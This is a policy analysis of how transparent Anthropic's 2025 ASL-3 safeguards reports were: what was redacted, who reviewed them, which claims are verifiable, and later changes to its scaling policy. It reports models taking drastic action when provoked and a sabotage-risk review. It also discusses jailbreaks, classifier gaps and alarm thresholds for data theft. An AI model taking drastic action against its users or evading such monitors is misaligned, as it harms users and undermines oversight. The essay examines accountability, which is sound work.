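The risk of helping attackers is the best of these reasons. A full threat model would show which routes to a biological weapon Anthropic's experts think are most likely to work, and perhaps which ones the classifiers cover less well. Anthropic gives the same reason for the brief outline in the activation report. It also applies to security, since a thief who knew how much outgoing data sets off an alarm could stay below that level.

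Commercial secrecy is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the policy, in which Anthropic calls its approach "exportable" and says it hopes other companies will adopt something similar. A competitor could learn the classifiers' general design from the published research. But the public report doesn't give the finished system's running cost or the share of legitimate requests it blocked, which another company would want to know before building its own.

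The weakest reason for withholding material is that the analysis was preliminary, because Anthropic could have published it with a warning, as it did with the trial in which novices used a working jailbreak. It labelled those results preliminary, and they favoured the safeguards. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld a less favourable result, but it could have given the same reason for doing so.

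The public version also doesn't mark where Anthropic removed text, so readers can't tell a deleted passage from one that Anthropic never wrote. For example, the public report gives no pass mark for red-teaming and no numerical limits for monitoring. If the internal version contains them, two of the main objections to Anthropic's case are partly mistaken; otherwise, those objections apply to the internal version too.

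### What the public reports leave out

The largest omission is the threat model. In an appendix to the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic lists the findings that address each of the policy's seven criteria. For the threat modelling criterion, which requires a compelling case, it says just that the details are "internal only". It also warns that the short summary in the main text does not fully explain or defend its threat models.

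Jared Kaplan revealed one of these details in an interview with Perrigo. He said that some biological weapons might kill people but probably wouldn't cause a pandemic, and that Anthropic was trying to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block every misuse of that kind. Neither report on the safeguards makes this distinction, so someone who read only the reports would not know that the classifiers might let through help with some lethal weapons.

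Anthropic also withheld its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms, citing confidentiality. It gives a brief outline in a table in the activation report, where it says the classifiers are consistent across platforms, the same access controls apply, and the bug bounty and threat intelligence cover every platform. Offline monitoring and rapid response also operate on all of them, but with "some technical implementation differences". Anthropic doesn't explain these differences, so readers can't judge whether a jailbreak would take longer to detect or fix on a partner's platform.

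The false positive rate on real traffic is also missing, although Anthropic's researchers had published one for their experimental classifiers three months earlier and published another for a later system in January 2026. The figure for the launch version probably would not have helped an attacker.

Anthropic's descriptions of the jailbreaks it found are vague and vary within its report. In the summary, it mentions "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Elsewhere it refers to "several jailbreaking methods" and to a "very small number" of highly effective universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says effective fixes were available for the jailbreaks it found, but not whether it had applied all of those fixes by launch.

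Anthropic was again more specific in an interview. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the bounty programme had so far turned up one universal jailbreak, which the company had patched, and that the researcher who found it received $25,000. The payment was close to the $26,000 maximum, so if the same scale applied, this jailbreak was probably among the most serious the programme was designed to find. The deployment safeguards report doesn't describe it separately.

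The reports also omit the results of the security audits, including what the auditors suggested and how many of their suggestions Anthropic adopted. Publishing unfixed weaknesses would be reckless, but Anthropic could have given the number of serious findings and the number it had resolved without helping anyone steal the model.

Anthropic's later publications support this distinction between details and totals. In 2026 it published the number of high-risk jailbreaks found in its bounty tests, the approximate number of users with exemptions and the bounty's average number of monthly participants. These disclosures show that Anthropic can publish such figures without explaining how to bypass its safeguards. They don't prove that similar figures would have been harmless in May 2025, because some information becomes less sensitive with time.

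### Who had to see the full report?

Version 2.2 of the policy sets out what different groups should receive and what they may do with it.

| Group | What they receive | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safeguards Report | Decide whether the safeguards meet the standard |
| Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The decision, the report and any feedback, before the company proceeds | No vote under this procedure |
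| A subset of staff | A minimally redacted version | Raise technical safety concerns |
| Staff with regular clearance | A summary without highly sensitive material | May report suspected breaches anonymously |
| Outside experts | Not specified | Advise on the assessments |
| A US government body | Notice that a model needs more than ASL-2 | None specified |
| The public | A summary without sensitive details | None |

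The public version of the deployment report contains much more than the summary the policy promises, and many criticisms of Anthropic's case are possible only because the company published so much of it.

The board can normally overrule a chief executive, but the policy requires Anthropic only to inform the board and the trust before it goes ahead, not to get their approval.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can also settle what the policy means where its wording is unintentionally ambiguous. Anthropic says in a footnote that it will follow the judgement of either one and try to clarify the wording in the next update. This rule is practical for a new kind of document, but several disputes about the ASL-3 safeguards depend on the meaning of ambiguous words, including "robust" and "insider", so the people who decide whether Anthropic has complied can also decide what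 the policy required.

The trust was meant to make the company more accountable, but it had not taken up all of its powers. Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites a May 2024 TIME report that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November. The company's website listed only four directors when Lovely wrote the article in May 2025, and Anthropic had not answered his question about this by publication.

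Employees are another check, and some of them see far more than the public does. Under the policy, they can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic must protect them from retaliation. They can take a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Someone who read the minimally redacted version and found it unconvincing could therefore say so, although confidentiality duties might prevent them from explaining why.

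#### Outside input and compliance reviews

Anthropic commits to asking outside experts for advice while it develops and carries out its assessments, and it "may" also consult them before the final decision. It will generally ask for outside feedback on the Safeguards Report and the two decision-makers' conclusions, but the stated purpose is to improve its future methods. For high-stakes decisions, it will "likely" ask for this feedback before deciding. Anthropic could follow all of this and still release a model before any outsider had commented on the complete argument.

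The policy also requires a third party to review Anthropic's compliance about once a year. The review covers the main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had approved a Safeguards Report but would not have to assess whether its conclusion was right.

Anthropic has admitted some breaches of its own policy. In October 2024, Anthropic published the results of a review of its first year under the policy, which found four shortcomings:

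- It had completed its latest round of model tests three days late.
- It had replaced a test named in the policy, which arguably required a change to the policy itself.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four problems posed minimal risk. The admissions count in its favour, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of these problems themselves. But Anthropic risked little by making them, and they don't show whether it would be as open about a breach that could delay a major release.

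#### Did anyone outside Anthropic read the unredacted version?

The trust should have received the report under this policy, but the trust is part of the company's own governance. It is unclear whether a government institute or an independent reviewer also read the full version.

Neither safeguards report says that the experts who advised on the threat models, or the partners who tested the classifiers, read the finished argument or agreed with it. The experts' advice on which threats matter most doesn't show that they endorsed the safeguards Anthropic then built.

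Anthropic planned to share a confidential list of CBRN capabilities with government AI institutes, which would help them judge where it drew the line, but the list is separate from the Safeguards Report. The policy also requires Anthropic to notify a US government body, but the notice need not include any evidence.

### Which claims could outsiders check?

Some of Anthropic's claims concern a product anyone can use, others concern the company's internal records and systems, and a few depend on its judgement or future conduct. The table gives the best check for each main claim.

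| Claim | Best check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The classifiers block harmful biology questions | Testing the public product | Anthropic removes users who keep trying to jailbreak Claude |
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Testing the public product | Failure to find one proves little |
| The classifiers work the same way on partners' platforms | Testing the public product | Testers can't see the monitoring |
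| Few legitimate requests are blocked | An auditor with access | Requires data on real traffic |
| Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days | An auditor with access | Requires records of every incident |
| The security controls protect the weights | An auditor with access | Requires tests of working systems |
| The threat model covers most of the risk | Trust in Anthropic and its experts | Rests on judgement about rare events |
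| Anthropic will act if public jailbreaks become common | Trust in Anthropic | Concerns future decisions |

#### Testing the public product

Independent testers can send Claude difficult questions, but Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak the model. Although this is a sensible precaution, the company can't easily distinguish an attacker from a researcher checking its claims. Bug bounty participants have permission to attack the system and know more about the classifiers' weaknesses than other outsiders, but their non-disclosure agreements prevent them from describing everything they found.

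Testers also lack a helpful-only model, so they can't easily measure how much detail a jailbreak has recovered. They can no longer repeat the tests on the launch system, because Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since May 2025.

It is easier to test for false positives, since harmless questions don't break any rules. If a tester sends *n* randomly chosen harmless questions and the system blocks none of them, a standard approximation gives the highest plausible false positive rate, with 95% confidence:

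*upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A tester would need to ask about 790 harmless questions without a single block to show that the rate of wrongly blocked harmless questions is below 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Anthropic's researchers measured in early 2025. A university biology department could do this, but its result would apply only to the kinds of questions it asked, and only Anthropic knows what mix of questions its users send.

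#### What an auditor could settle

An auditor with the right records could answer several of the factual questions in this case. An auditor would need only the dated decisions about Opus 4 and a record of the controls in place at the time to settle whether Anthropic was out of compliance before it narrowed the security standard on 14 May, as Ryan Greenblatt suspected. An auditor could also calculate the average time between discovering a jailbreak and fixing it, or examine the scores from the trial with novices.

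Audits have limits too. The policy calls for auditors to check a sample of the security controls, which can miss the broken ones. Suppose that 5 out of 100 controls don't work and an auditor picks 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the broken ones is

*(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 32%*

The auditor would find nothing wrong almost one time in three. A good auditor would improve the odds of finding a problem by concentrating on the most important controls, but even a clean audit wouldn't show that every control worked.

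#### What remains a matter of trust

No auditor can confirm that Anthropic has identified the most likely attackers, because nobody has enough real cases to test that conclusion. Reviewers could read the experts' advice, check whether Anthropic represented it fairly, and offer a second opinion on who the likely attackers are.

Promises about the future are even harder to check. Anthropic promises only to "consider costly remediations" if public jailbreaks become far more common than expected, and it could keep that promise without adopting any.

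### What outside commentators concluded

On the day of the launch, Perrigo made the basic criticism that Anthropic judges its own compliance with the policy. But he also wrote that the company had kept to it so far, and that without regulation by Congress, the policy was one of the few constraints on any AI company. Greenblatt raised his doubts about security the next day, and the public record isn't detailed enough to show whether Anthropic had kept to the policy.

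Lovely was more worried that Anthropic could change the policy itself. He asked a spokesperson what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic can update the policy at any time. Only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the trust. This procedure takes place entirely within Anthropic's own governance. Lovely argues that transparency would mean flagging every change important enough to go through it. That modest request would have covered both the ASL-4 promise and the footnote about insiders.

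Zvi Mowshowitz was much more favourable. In *Claude 4 You*, he called Anthropic's disclosures about the new models "a treasure trove" and thought the company had responded reasonably by applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. He mainly praised its willingness to report disturbing behaviour by its models, such as their readiness to take drastic action when users provoked them. That openness makes it less likely that Anthropic would hide bad news about the safeguards, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence about them.

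Most of these commentators thought other developers were worse. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic does some of the research "unlike everyone else". Lovely noted that Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report, which had little detail when it first appeared in April 2025. He also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. One reader of his article thought that companies which neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions were far worse than Anthropic. These comparisons are a good reason not to punish Anthropic for its openness, since critics have less to examine when a company publishes nothing, but they don't show whether the safeguards were sufficient.

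The most detailed institutional assessment covers the rules that replaced the 2025 policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They concluded that for now the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". Their overall view was still fairly positive, and became more so as they studied the new policy. They particularly valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it decided to go ahead with a model, and knew of no other frontier AI company that did this in a structured way.

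Mowshowitz was harsher about the same policy. The policy requires Anthropic to make a good argument that the risk is acceptable, and lets Anthropic decide what counts as one. He thought a company could always convince itself if the stakes were high enough. His criticism applies equally to the May 2025 report, in which Anthropic defined "robust", gathered the evidence and decided that its safeguards had passed.

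### Secrecy and confidential review

Anthropic could have shown the full report to independent reviewers who agreed to keep the sensitive parts secret, and let them publish their conclusions. Readers still would not have seen the threat model, but they would have known whether competent outsiders found it convincing and whether the redactions changed the overall picture.

Anthropic tried this a few months later with its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the risk that Opus 4 might itself take harmful actions against its developers' wishes. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the report as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". It published METR's review alongside one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team.

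According to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a post on LessWrong, Anthropic made clear which of its beliefs rested on redacted material. As part of the review, Anthropic gave that material to METR, which checked that the redactions were justified and that the evidence supported Anthropic's claims. METR also interviewed an employee to verify many of the claims. The post praises this process as a good answer to people who worry that AI developers might lie about their safety testing.

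The reviewers raised concerns as well as approving what they read. Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the report, said they largely agreed with the two reviews and saw many ways to improve both the report and the safeguards, but they didn't accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Readers could therefore see informed people disagree, which the deployment safeguards report doesn't offer.

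The pilot was an easier test than a review of the ASL-3 safeguards would have been. Anthropic had already concluded that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, so the policy didn't depend on the report and a critical review could not have blocked a release. Anthropic also took more than two months to finish the report after it stopped gathering evidence, from 20 August to 26 October 2025. A company preparing a major launch would be reluctant to wait that long, though it could let the reviewers start early or publish their findings after the release.

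A suitable reviewer also has to understand the subject. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic considers broader external review impractical for now because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand. Anthropic's objection is weaker for biological weapons than for most AI risks, because the biosecurity specialists and government institutes it was already working with had the expertise to understand a confidential threat model. Some had probably helped write parts of it, so finding experts who had not would have been harder.

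Reviewers in any small field find it hard to be independent. Here, they need Anthropic's cooperation to get access, and they may hope to be invited back. METR is also connected to the policy, which Anthropic says it designed in the spirit of a framework METR introduced. This isn't a reason to doubt METR's honesty, but a reviewer who shares a company's general approach may be less likely to question it, so Anthropic should use several reviewers with different backgrounds.

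Even an excellent review of a report can miss a fault the company doesn't know about. For example, an outside reader of the Safeguards Report would have had no reason to suspect that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. An auditor might have found the gap by asking for the inventory of deployed models that Anthropic had promised to keep and sending a few test prompts to every system on it, provided those platforms were listed.

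Confidential review would have taken time and required Anthropic to give up some control over the result, but it would have given the public a reason to believe claims that nobody outside the company could check. The arguments for secrecy don't apply to such a review, because the reviewers would have kept the information confidential.

### What the rules have required since 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic describes the May 2025 deployment safeguards report as a "proto-Risk Report" that had proved useful. Anthropic lists four reasons it may redact public Risk Reports: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Preliminary analysis is no longer on the list, though the wording still allows for other reasons.

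The new policy also provides for external review. Anthropic must choose reviewers who know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. They receive an unredacted or minimally redacted report and publish their assessment of its reasoning.

The conditions that trigger a review are very narrow. Williams and Freund explain that the model must be "highly capable" and Anthropic must consider the report "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields important to international security. That requires far more capability than helping a novice make a known weapon. A report like the one from May 2025 would not have triggered a review, however much Anthropic had removed from it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that none of its current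 models required a review, but that it was already running pilots.

Since then, the trust has gained more power to start a review. Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, allows it to request an external review of a Risk Report without waiting for Anthropic to decide that the two conditions apply. It also allows the trust to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and entitles it to regular briefings. This is a significant improvement on version 2.2, under which the trust only received the report. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 also requires both the board and the trust to approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk created by everyone else's.

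Version 3.4, from 8 July 2026, requires public Risk Reports to show where Anthropic has redacted something. Anthropic had already begun to do this. The table of contents in its February 2026 report lists one section as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that something is missing and roughly where it belongs, which they can't know from the May 2025 report.

The same update loosened two other rules. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. Now Anthropic must share it with at least 200 employees, but can choose which ones. That is still a large group, probably larger than the one that saw the minimally redacted version under the 2025 policy. Anthropic may also divide a report among several external reviewers, as long as at least one of them evaluates each part. This makes it easier to match sections with specialists and limits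 how many secrets any one person learns. But perhaps nobody outside the company will read the entire argument, so the reviewers could all miss a weakness in how its parts fit together.

Anthropic's policy page does not mention an external review in its entry introducing the August 2026 Risk Report. The entry is only a short summary, so a review may still have taken place.

Governments have also begun to require some of this information. Williams and Freund consider the Risk Reports broadly similar in content to what California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expect from companies. Under the California law, this includes quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. In May 2025, the only commitment to a government in Anthropic's policy was a voluntary one to notify a US agency when a model needed stronger protection.
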